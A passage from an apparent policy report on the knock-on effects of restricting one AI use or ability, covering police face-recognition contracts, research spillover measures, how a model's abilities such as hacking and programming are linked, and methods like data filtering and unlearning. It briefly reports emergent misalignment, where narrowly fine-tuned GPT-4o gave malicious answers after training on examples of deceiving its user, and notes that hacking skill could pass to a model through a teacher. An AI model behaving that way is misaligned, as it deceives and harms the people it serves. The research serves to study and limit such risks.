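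The companies with police contracts were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting. Only 1 per cent of companies with a politically motivated contract exported between 2014 and 2021. The estimate can exceed that share because it gives more weight to companies with many subsidiaries, so it is a poor guide to a typical small company.

The researchers then looked for harm to face-recognition companies that never won a contract. Those in the same prefecture as a winner released about as much software as before. Those in the same parent group as a winner released 1.4 more commercial products over two years. Those in places with unrest released 9.8 more, though this estimate is very imprecise. The increase is also nearly twice that of the companies that won contracts, so something else, such as a change in local policy, probably contributed.

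Beraja and colleagues found no sign of harm in any of the three groups, but they had data only on face-recognition companies, so they could not tell whether police contracts drew engineers away from medical AI.

### What a ban on police face recognition would take away

A ban on police use would end both data-rich and data-scarce contracts. A company that would have won a data-rich contract would lose the 1.9 commercial products linked to the extra footage, and the full loss from missing data is probably larger, because data-scarce contracts also provide footage. The company might also lose some of the 5.8 products that followed even a data-scarce contract, but part of that increase may come from the contract's income or from the growth of companies good enough to win one.

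Most of the lost products would be closely related to the banned one, such as software that tracks shoppers around a store. A shopkeeper would see this as unintended harm, while someone who supported the ban to protect privacy might welcome it. The ban would also take a working tool away from the police. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja and colleagues estimate that a one-standard-deviation increase in the stock of police AI reduced the effect of protest-friendly weather on unrest by a quarter.

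Both studies measure the effects of expanding police work, and a ban would not simply reverse those effects. Companies would keep the algorithms they had already trained unless the law required them to delete both the algorithms and the footage. They could also move engineers from police software to commercial software immediately. Commercial output might therefore hold steady or rise at first, then fall behind as the old algorithms went out of date.

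The size of the data effect also depends on what the contract allows. A company that may process footage only on police computers, and may not train its own products on it, gains little that it can use elsewhere. Banning police use in a city with such contracts would do much less harm to other users. A government could replace lost data by supplying similar data for permitted uses, but giving street footage to companies that supply AI to shops would defeat the purpose of a privacy law. Supplying data makes more sense for satellite images or, with safeguards, health records, two other areas where Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman expect government data to matter.

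The contracts date from before large language models, and face recognition needs a very specific kind of data. A general-purpose model learns from many sources, so one customer's data may matter less, unless the use produces records found nowhere else. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be such a use. A company whose models run thousands of experiments also collects the code, results and failures, and it could train ordinary programming tools on them. A ban would stop that supply, but the Chinese estimates don't show how much that would matter.

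### Measuring who learns from whose research

Ideas also reach other companies, whose engineers read a company's patents and take apart its products. Nobody records most of this learning, so economists estimate it from how similar the companies' technologies are. The economist Adam Jaffe introduced the usual measure in 1986. It describes each company by the share of its patents in each technology class. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, use 426 classes and write the closeness of companies i and j as

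TECH_ij = (T_i · T_j) / (|T_i| × |T_j|)

T_i is the list of company i's patent shares. To get T_i · T_j, one multiplies the two companies' shares in each class and adds up the results. |T_i| is the square root of T_i · T_i. Closeness is 1 for companies with identical shares and 0 for companies with no class in common. A company's spillover pool in year t is then the research of all other companies, weighted by closeness:

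SPILLTECH_it = Σ TECH_ij × G_jt (summed over every company j except i)

G_jt is company j's research stock, meaning the research it has accumulated over the years.

This example uses three invented companies and two patent classes, image analysis and language processing. Company A makes police cameras and has patent shares of (0.8, 0.2). Company B reads medical scans and has (0.6, 0.4), and company C translates documents and has (0.1, 0.9). For A and B, T_A · T_B is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Dividing by √0.68 × √0.52, or about 0.595, gives a closeness of 0.94. The same steps give 0.35 for A and C. If a restriction reduces A's research stock by 10, B's pool falls by 9.4 and C's by 3.5. A ban on new research would shrink these pools only gradually, because A's earlier research stays in the stock.

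Jaffe's measure assumes that no knowledge passes between different classes, so all of C's loss comes from classes in which both A and C hold patents. This is a serious flaw when estimating how much a restriction on one use affects others. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, therefore also use the Mahalanobis version, which links two classes more strongly the more often the same companies patent in both. If that link were 0.5 in the example, the same cut would lower B's pool by 13.1 and C's by 8.4. The two measures have different scales, so only the ratio of the losses is comparable. C's loss is 37 per cent of B's under Jaffe's measure and 64 per cent under the Mahalanobis measure.

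A company's research can also hurt competitors by taking their customers. Bloom and colleagues' 2010 draft gives the example of IBM, Apple, Intel and Motorola, which had similar technology. Of the four, only IBM and Apple competed in personal computers, and only Intel and Motorola in semiconductors. Such differences let economists separately measure what a company learns from others with similar technology and what it loses to competitors. If a company had to stop its research, a direct competitor might lose ideas but gain sales.

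Companies with similar technology may also do well at the same time because they share a new opportunity. To isolate the effect of research, Bloom and colleagues used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which made research cheaper for some companies than for others. They concluded that the gross return to society from research was at least twice the return to the company that paid for it. Lucking and colleagues extended the analysis to 1,985 American companies and data up to 2015, and estimated returns of 57.7 per cent to society and 13.6 per cent to the company.

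If those figures held for AI, a company's own loss from cutting a little research would be less than a quarter of society's loss. But they are averages across many industries, and they leave out the harm a dangerous product might do. The spillovers are also harder to measure than the two percentages suggest. When Lucking and colleagues used the tax incentives, their estimate of the link between a company's spillover pool and its market value fell by two-thirds. Patents also miss whatever companies keep secret, which may include much of what AI developers know about training models.

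### How far research spreads between fields

Myers and Lanahan (2022), in *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, measured spillovers without assuming that they stay within a field. They studied grants from the US Department of Energy to small companies. Some states automatically add money to these grants, so some projects get more funding for reasons unrelated to their promise. According to the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, matching the text of the grants to patent classes let the researchers look beyond the companies that received the money.

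For every patent that grant recipients produced, other inventors who benefited from the research produced three more. About 60 per cent of these spillovers were in the United States, and many were in technologies substantially different from those the grants targeted. In an earlier draft, Lanahan and Myers concluded that it costs far more to produce a patent in one chosen technology than a patent of any kind. Governments may find it equally hard to reduce research in one field without reducing it in others.

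If a restriction worked like a grant in reverse, it would prevent three patents elsewhere for each one it prevented in the target field. The true figure for AI is probably lower, because a grant adds money to research as a whole, whereas a ban lets companies spend the same money on something else. Public research may also spread further than private research, and most of the research that an AI ban would stop is private. Dyevre (2024) found that publicly funded patents were more than twice as likely as private ones to rely on scientific publications, and were cited by patents in a wider range of classes.

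*The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017), a statistical analysis of patents from organisations that serve the military, reports no significant difference between the rates at which military and civilian technologies spread, even though much military research is secret. The data predate the recent growth of military AI. Chatham House (2026), a British foreign-policy institute, forecasts that defence investment in dual-use AI will produce spillovers that could help smaller markets develop. A ban on military AI could therefore slow civilian work, but neither source shows by how much.

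The fields within AI overlap a great deal. In *AI Patents in the United States and China*, Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) sorted patents into seven fields, including vision, speech and hardware, and found that 46 per cent of American AI patents and 49 per cent of Chinese ones belonged to at least two. A restriction on research in one field would therefore often cover inventions that also belong to another. This overlap does not prove that progress in one field causes progress in another, since a single invention can combine two mature techniques.

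There is some evidence that AI research helps later development, though within the same field. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) reports that when Chinese research institutions filed more AI patents in a technical field, companies filed more in that field in the following years. Patents by individuals had no similar effect, which makes a general AI boom a less likely explanation. The benefits also depend on who is there to use the research. *The network advantage* (Barabuffi, Cricchio and colleagues, 2026) found that in 26 Chinese regions, joint AI publications with other regions led to more AI patents, but almost only where private companies did most of the research.

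Citations between research papers give a better idea of which fields depend on which. In *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined 106,622 papers from leading conferences between 2000 and 2024. They compared how often fields cited themselves and each other with the rates expected by chance. Computer vision papers cited other vision papers at 5.3 times the chance rate. The only field to cite another more often than chance was vision, which cited machine learning, the field that develops general methods, at 1.1 times the chance rate. Machine-learning papers cited each of the other fields at no more than 0.3 times the chance rate.

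Vision and language research have become more dependent on machine learning. Over the period, the rate at which vision papers cited machine learning rose from 0.8 to 1.3 times chance, and the rate for language papers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. This suggests that restricting research on general methods would harm vision and language research much more than restricting either of those would harm general methods.

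Li and colleagues' classification probably exaggerates this imbalance, because it assigns each paper to a field by the conference that published it. Faster R-CNN, a well-known method for detecting objects in pictures, therefore counts as machine learning. Other vision research that proves widely useful may also not be counted as vision.

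## How far one ability of an AI model depends on the others

A company that stops selling face recognition to the police can keep selling software to shops. Leaving one ability out of a general-purpose AI model is harder, because all its abilities share the same numerical settings. How much else the developer must give up depends largely on which part of the training produced the ability.

### How a model gains its abilities

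Developers build a large language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing and code, and picks up some knowledge of nearly every subject. During post-training, developers improve it on particular tasks. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model to reproduce good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of attempt that scored well.

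Suppose a finished model can break into 60 of 100 test systems. If pretraining and ordinary programming practice would have enabled it to break into 45, and practice on security tasks added the other 15, then a ban on security practice would leave a model that can still break into 45. To get well below that, the developer would have to train the model less on programming. If pretraining and programming practice would have enabled it to break into only 15, the same ban would remove most of the skill without reducing the model's programming ability.

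This example treats the contributions as adding up, but they may not. RL needs some successful attempts to reward, so a model that could barely program would never break into anything and would learn nothing from the practice. The survey *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026) suggests that RL on mathematics, code and science mainly draws out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. If that is also true of security, a model whose developer skips the practice still has the knowledge, and somebody with access to the model's settings could draw it out later.

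### The case for tight links: Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. It gave selected companies and software maintainers access so they could repair their systems first. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes the model's security skills as "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills", where "agentic" means that the model carries out long tasks by itself. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* explains that a model that can understand and modify complex software can also find the weak points in it.

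According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to have these skills, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* makes a stronger claim, that Anthropic didn't train the model on security-related tasks at all. If a developer included thousands of security exercises in a model's programming training without intending to teach it hacking, the first claim would still be true but the second would be false.

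Other abilities improved at the same time, as Anthropic's account would suggest. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which reports tests of the model, combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index of general ability. The index had been rising fairly steadily, but in the period leading up to Mythos Preview it rose between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast, depending on where the earlier and later periods are divided. Anthropic attributes this to advances by its human researchers but keeps the details secret. Outside testers also gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem. It rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Claude Opus 4.6, the company's previous best model, found two. So the ability that a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) would target improved along with the ability to attack computers.

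The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, independently measured Claude Mythos Preview's security skills. It uses "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model breaks into a system to retrieve hidden text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73 per cent of expert-level exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a person about 20 hours. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Nobody was defending the network, so the result may not apply to a well-defended one.

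AISI also tracks the length of the security tasks that the best models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that this length doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024 to February 2026. For software engineering in general, figures from the evaluator METR imply a doubling time of 4.2 months. The difference could be noise, because leaving out any single model changes AISI's figure to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The similar growth in the two abilities may well have a common cause, but companies may also have been working hard on both.

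### The case for loose links

Another explanation for Mythos Preview's leap in hacking ability is that Anthropic may have used RL on security tasks on a large scale, perhaps for the first time. Security suits this kind of training unusually well. The internet has an enormous variety of real software to practise on, and checking whether an attack worked is far easier than inventing one, so a program can do the scoring. Anthropic also already had the sealed test environments it would need, because it had built them to train its models to write code. If this explanation is right, a bigger pretrained model made Mythos Preview somewhat better at most things, and the training on security tasks produced the much larger gain in hacking.

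SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI, a competitor of Anthropic, directly trained its programming model GPT-5.3-Codex to identify software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treats as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, though OpenAI had no definitive evidence that it reached that level. OpenAI's approach makes it more plausible that Anthropic also trained a model directly for security, but is no evidence that it did.

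The main evidence for this explanation is how uneven the gains were. In the table below, the ExploitGym results come from *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), and the others come from the two news accounts of the launch. The last column compares odds (successes divided by failures), because rises from 2 to 17 per cent and from 67 to 83 per cent are hard to compare directly.

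| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Turn a known flaw into a working attack | 1.7% | 17.5% | 12.5 |
| GraphWalks | Search a very long text | 38.7% | 80% | 6.3 |
| CyberGym | Exploit flaws in real software | 66.6% | 83.1% | 2.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Carry out programming tasks on a command line | 65.4% | 82% | 2.4 |
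| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Answer expert questions in many subjects | 53.1% | 64.7% | 1.6 |

The ability to build complete attacks improved far more than anything else in the table. But the gain on CyberGym, another security test, was almost the same as the gain in ordinary programming. There was also a large gain on GraphWalks, which is unrelated to security, so a sudden jump in one ability was not limited to hacking. The GraphWalks gain might have come from targeted training too.

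General improvement could also have produced the jump on ExploitGym, because a working attack takes many steps and one failure ruins it. If an attack had ten steps, and a model's chance of getting each one right equalled its score on Terminal-Bench, Opus 4.6 would complete 1.4 per cent of attacks (0.654¹⁰) and Mythos Preview 13.7 per cent (0.82¹⁰), a roughly tenfold rise from programming skill alone. The number of steps is an assumption, and real steps differ in difficulty, but the calculation shows that a large jump in completed attacks is weak evidence of special training.

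Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview's leap in cyber ability was confined to part of cybersecurity work. The paper combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test building attacks, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90 per cent interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

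It is unclear how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May, but Anthropic had just offered up to $100 million of free use to look for them, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier models had apparently found most of its flaws already. That fits the idea that the ability to find flaws improves with programming skill, but leaves open whether the ability to build attacks does too.

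### What would decide between the two accounts

Anthropic could settle much of this from its own records. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and the company could publish the security scores of those copies, along with the dates when any security tasks were added to the training. If the scores rose sharply before the first such task was added, general improvement caused the rise. Anthropic's description of the training lists only broad types of data and doesn't break down the tasks used in post-training.

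An experiment would be better still. A developer could take one pretrained model and give it two courses of post-training that cost the same, one with security tasks and the other with ordinary programming in their place. If S₀ is the pretrained model's security score, S₁ the score after ordinary programming and S₂ the score after the course with security tasks, the share of the gain that depends on those tasks is

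(S₂ − S₁) / (S₂ − S₀)

With scores of 2, 12 and 17, security tasks account for one third of the gain, so banning them would leave two thirds in place. The developer would also have to compare the two versions at ordinary programming to find out how much the ban would worsen the model for everyone else. Repeating the experiment on a smaller pretrained model would test another prediction of the loose account, that the right practice matters more than size.

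Nobody has published such an experiment on a leading model. The closest evidence comes from Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic did not specifically train for security. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5 is better than its predecessor at finding flaws, but substantially worse at exploiting them than Claude Mythos 5, released a month earlier. The comparison is loose, since the two models may differ in size and many other ways. Together with Epoch AI's review, this evidence suggests that each account may be right about part of the skill.

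The scope of a restriction depends on where the skill comes from. If it comes with programming ability, lawmakers can hold it back only by holding back programming ability too. If it comes from practice, they can forbid the practice with little effect on programmers. But the ban then has to cover everyone who has a decent programming model and can build the exercises, a much larger group than the companies able to train a model like Mythos.

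### How closely benchmark scores move together

Several groups have looked for links between abilities by comparing the scores of many models. If abilities are tightly linked, models that are good at one thing should be good at the others. *AI Cartography* (2026) describes the two extremes as statistical models. In one, each benchmark measures a separate ability, so a model's mathematics score doesn't help predict how well it follows instructions. In the other, a single general ability accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common, and the remaining variation in scores is noise.

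AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two tests of coding, and only a little lower, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories.

Researchers usually sum up such data with principal component analysis. They put all the scores on a common scale and look for the weighted sum of them, called the first component, that varies most from model to model. The share of all variation that it captures depends on how strongly the benchmarks agree. In the simple case where every pair among k benchmarks has the same correlation r, the share is

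(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With r = 0.73 and ten benchmarks, this comes to about 76 per cent, compared with 10 per cent if r = 0. Using fewer benchmarks makes the general factor look slightly stronger. With five, the same correlation gives 78 per cent.

By published estimates, a single factor accounts for between about half and 90 per cent of the variation in AI models' benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the first component captured about half of the variation across many benchmarks from 2023 onwards. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work by Ilić and Gignac that attributed 65.6 per cent to a general factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which used a related method on 156 models and ten benchmarks, reports 75 per cent, and *One Capability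 or Many?* (2026) reports 79.4 per cent for recent leading models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90 per cent, but that analysis covers only five benchmarks and 19 models.

A large first component could arise by chance in a small dataset, so several of these studies repeated the calculation on random numbers. In *One Capability or Many?*, the first component had a size of 9.53, compared with 1.79 for random data, and no other component was larger than expected by chance. However, in a 2023 study of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found three factors rather than one, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These factors were only moderately correlated with one another.

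The variation in scores that the general factor doesn't explain is partly noise and partly real. Epoch AI's second component, which only just beat chance, was associated with strength in operating computers and doing office work, and with weakness in vision and the hardest mathematics. It was called "Claudiness" because the models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and long tasks, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* also found almost no correlation (0.04) between a coding test and a hard test of general knowledge, but some of its comparisons rest on as few as five models.

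Even a correlation of 1 between two abilities would not show that training one improves the other. Suppose a laboratory has a mathematics team and a security team that share nothing, and each adds 10 points a year to the model's score in its own subject. Across five yearly models, the two scores would be perfectly correlated. If the government shut down the security team, the mathematics score would still rise by 10 points a year.

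Real laboratories behave rather like this one, because they work on everything their customers want. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models so far apart in time would rank the same way on almost any test. It distinguishes a "deep" world, where developers can only raise one underlying ability, from a "contingent" world, where they have to pay for each ability separately. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the large sums that developers spend on specialised training tasks as better evidence.

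A targeted restriction would do little collateral damage if the links between a model's abilities are contingent, but a great deal if they are deep. To find out which is the case, researchers have to change one ability deliberately and see how the others change.

### Training one ability and testing the others

Academic researchers take small models whose settings are public, test them in several subjects, train them in one, and test them again. The results differ greatly by subject.

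*When Domains Interact* (2026) took Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model that had only been pretrained, and trained separate copies of it with RL on data from four domains. Every copy gained about 20 percentage points on MATH500, a standard mathematics test, including those trained on other subjects. Scores on hard science questions also rose with training in other subjects, though less readily. Scores on logic and puzzles hardly changed unless the model had been trained on logic or puzzles.

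So the spillover is stronger in one direction than the other. A ban on training in mathematics would have done almost nothing to hold back this model's mathematics, while a ban on training with puzzles would have held back its puzzle-solving quite well. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* suggests that mathematics, code and science are so common in pretraining data that almost any practice brings them out, whereas abstract logic is rarer. Part of the gain in mathematics may be more superficial, because a freshly pretrained model often fails by rambling or never stating a final answer, and practice in any subject would fix this.

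If the explanation is right, a model's ability in security may be hard to separate from its ability in mathematics, because pretraining data contain a lot of code and writing about flaws in code. However, none of these experiments tested hacking, and the model used was far smaller than Mythos Preview.

In the other direction, training on mathematics brings modest gains in other subjects. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) trained two small models on mathematics with several kinds of RL, and their scores in coding and general reasoning stayed level or rose slightly. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also found limited gains outside mathematics, and found that the training method mattered more. RL left the model's other skills fairly even, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics made some of them worse.

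The same training can help one model and harm another. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares a Qwen model and Google's Gemma 3 after training on the same mathematics data. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding code to the Qwen model's training improved its coding without improving everything else. After supervised fine-tuning, Gemma 3 got worse at everything outside the subject it was trained on. A regulator who tested a restriction's side effects on one company's model could therefore be badly wrong about its side effects on another's.

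A model can also gain an ability from another model while training on a seemingly unrelated subject. In on-policy distillation, a small "student" model writes its own answers and a stronger "teacher" model corrects them piece by piece. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) reports that students generally improved at mathematics even when all their questions were about code or science. For a given line of teachers, changing the subject of the questions made less difference than switching to a teacher of different origin.

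This complicates any rule that restricts an ability by restricting training data. The student still gained mathematical ability from the teacher after every mathematics question was removed. If security skills pass on in the same way, a company could train a model on harmless programming questions, corrected by a model that is good at hacking, and the trained model would gain some hacking ability too. A rule would then have to cover the choice of teacher as well as the choice of questions.

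### When narrow training changes unrelated behaviour

Narrow training can also change a model's behavior, as well as its abilities. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 examples of answers that contained insecure code without mentioning the security holes. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

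Two comparisons narrowed down the cause. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, so fine-tuning on code did not by itself cause the effect. Models also stayed normal when the user in the training examples had asked for the same insecure code for a computer security class, so the insecure code alone was not enough either. The effect required examples in which the assistant appeared to be deceiving its user. The model seems to have learned something like a general habit of acting badly from them.

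Emergent misalignment is weaker evidence about abilities, since learning to write insecure code did not make GPT-4o better or worse at chemistry. It does show that a developer cannot tell from the subject matter of training how far its effects will spread. Training on code that was indistinguishable to a security scanner had quite different effects depending on the request that came before the code. A developer who trains a model to do one thing badly, even for a good reason, would therefore have to check its answers on seemingly unrelated subjects.

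## Removing or blocking one dangerous ability

A developer that wants to restrict one dangerous ability can delete text from the training data, leave out certain practice tasks, remove the ability from the finished model through further training, block requests as they arrive, or reserve the ability for people it has checked. The earlier it acts, the less it can distinguish between users. If it deletes papers on viruses from the training data, the model will be less useful on that subject to terrorists and vaccine researchers alike. If it blocks questions about viruses instead, it can lift the block for the researchers.

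### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing texts about a subject from a model's training data prevents the model from learning that subject. They chose biology that is close to weapons work but harmless in itself. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on the full collection of texts and the others on filtered versions.

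Software first checked every document against a blocklist of terms, which a language model had picked out of 24,453 documents on risky biology. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by one of the research groups involved. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the collection. A small language model, which had learned from labelled examples to tell risky biology from ordinary biology, then selected which of the rest to delete. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for the training.

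In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the second check and deleted everything the blocklist caught, about one pretraining document in twelve. Many of those documents were probably harmless, because a list with words like "pathogen" on it will catch a lot of ordinary medical writing. In the last stage of training, the blocklist alone removed 9.36 per cent of documents, while the two checks together removed 4.96 per cent, so the small model used for the second check cleared nearly half of what the blocklist had caught.

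A model can score 46 per cent on the standard multiple-choice test of risky biology by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers therefore also had the models judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They also scored below the unfiltered model on a version of the multiple-choice test that left out the easily guessed questions.

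Filtering caused no measurable loss in 53 subjects outside the filtered area or in tests of common sense and reading. Its effect on closely related subjects is less clear. The researchers tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genomics because these overlapped too much with the risky material. The results therefore don't cover the users most likely to be affected, such as vaccine designers, who rely heavily on virology.

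Filtering training data keeps certain facts out of a model, but the model can still answer questions about a biology paper that its user supplies. This weakens the protection but also limits how much filtering harms honest researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use papers in a separate database and give only trusted users access.

The models' ignorance also survived 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on risky biology, more than ten times as much as the best earlier safeguards could withstand. Such durability matters most for models that anyone can download, because their developers can't take the copies back.

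Anthropic ran a similar experiment on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch. One model in each pair was trained on all the data, and the other on data from which a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, had removed harmful documents. Both models saw the same number of documents, so any difference between them could not be explained by one having less training data.

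Filtering lowered the model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's real knowledge, or 2.9 of 8.7 points. Scores for prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, and ordinary chemistry and biology did not fall significantly. But the unfiltered model had very little knowledge of weapons. A model that scored 85 per cent would still score 65 per cent if a filter removed a third of its knowledge.

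Developers can filter out more dangerous material by setting a stricter threshold, but this weakens the model's ordinary chemistry and biology before its other abilities. They also can't judge a filter well from a few sample documents. In Chen and colleagues' tests on artificial documents, the most accurate classifier was a large model that followed written instructions. When they added it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the test of dangerous knowledge than a model trained without filtering. A law that required developers to filter their data would therefore have to require tests of the trained model as well as the filter.

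*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters more finely than earlier work. It removes individual tokens rather than whole documents, so a long article could in principle lose one passage and keep the rest. The experiment used medicine as the subject to remove. For a model with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering meant that a developer would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level in medicine. Filtering worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models in all these experiments are small by current standards. But filtering can remove a valuable subject, such as medicine, as thoroughly as a dangerous one.

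### Leaving out practice tasks

A developer can also change the tasks a model practises in training without changing the text it reads. Anthropic tried this, or something similar, with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, but did not explain how.

Programming improved anyway. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, the score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs, rose from 53.4 per cent for Opus 4.6 to 64.3 per cent for Opus 4.7. On the security test CyberGym, the score slipped from 73.8 to 73.1 per cent. (Anthropic had earlier reported 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, so it evidently ran the test differently the second time.) The odds of success on SWE-bench Pro rose by a factor of nearly 1.6. If the odds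 on CyberGym had risen as much, Opus 4.7 would have scored about 82 per cent.

The nine-point shortfall is only a rough estimate of the effect of Anthropic's efforts, because some scores fall from one version to the next for no announced reason. Opus 4.7 also dropped from 83.7 to 79.3 per cent on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web. That drop may have been an accident, in which case some of the CyberGym shortfall could be too, or it may have been a side effect of suppressing cyber skills, in which case the method also weakened an ability it wasn't meant to. Mowshowitz, reviewing the model's system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, judged its cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

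The ability stayed flat only briefly. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 without its safeguards was somewhat better than Opus 4.7 on most cyber tests, though still far behind Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic left deliberate cyber training out of Claude Opus 5, released in July. The table uses Anthropic's figures to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 and with Mythos 5, the company's strongest cyber model at the time. The cyber tests ran without the usual blocks on requests.

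| Test | What the model has to do | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Repair real software | 69.2% | 79.2% | 80% (as Fable 5) |
| ProgramBench, first session | Rebuild a program without seeing its code | 80% | 83% | 84% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any success | Find a flaw in open-source software | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known crashes into a working attack | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
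| CyScenarioBench | Carry out a multi-stage attack | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Fable 5 is the generally available form of Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards. Judging by these scores, Opus 5 lost almost no programming ability. It trailed Mythos 5 mainly in turning flaws into attacks. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic presents this gap as deliberate, though other differences between the models may contribute to it.

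Opus 5 produced 131 working Firefox attacks in 250 attempts, compared with only 22 for Opus 4.8, so general progress increased the number about sixfold without any deliberate cyber training. Leaving out that training may have limited the increase, but it did not prevent it.

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 also depends on the kind of attack. AISI found an early version of Opus 5 about as capable as Mythos 5 at attacking simulated company networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. Opus 5 completed one full network attack in eight of ten attempts, and AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly protected companies once it was inside their networks. Such attacks seem to depend less on building sophisticated exploits and more on persistence and general technical skill.

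Two models can have similar general technical skill but very different cyber skill. Anthropic says it did not optimise Opus 5 or the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 for cyber work. On FrontierBench, a set of hard technical tasks, Sonnet 5 scored 17 per cent, close to the 18.7 per cent of Opus 4.8. On CyScenarioBench, a test of cyber skill, Sonnet 5 scored 3.3 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 24.4 per cent. Holding back an ability may be easier in a model that is well short of the frontier.

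This measure most hurts security workers who need to build an attack to prove that a flaw matters. Software companies often have more reported flaws than they can repair at once, and they can use working attacks to decide which to repair first.

### Training a model to forget

Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects examples of the knowledge it wants to remove and of the knowledge it wants to keep, then trains the model further on both. Early methods trained the model to get worse at predicting the unwanted text. Researchers found that the knowledge often came back, or that the model lost useful abilities too. O'Brien and colleagues quote a 2023 explanation that such training usually puts a thin "wrapper" over an ability and leaves the ability in place.

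Circuit breaking is one of the stronger methods. It trains a model to keep its original patterns of internal activity when it reads harmless texts, but to produce unrelated patterns when it reads harmful ones, so that it can't process them properly. A variant also searches for disturbances to this activity that bring the harmful knowledge back, and trains the model to resist them.

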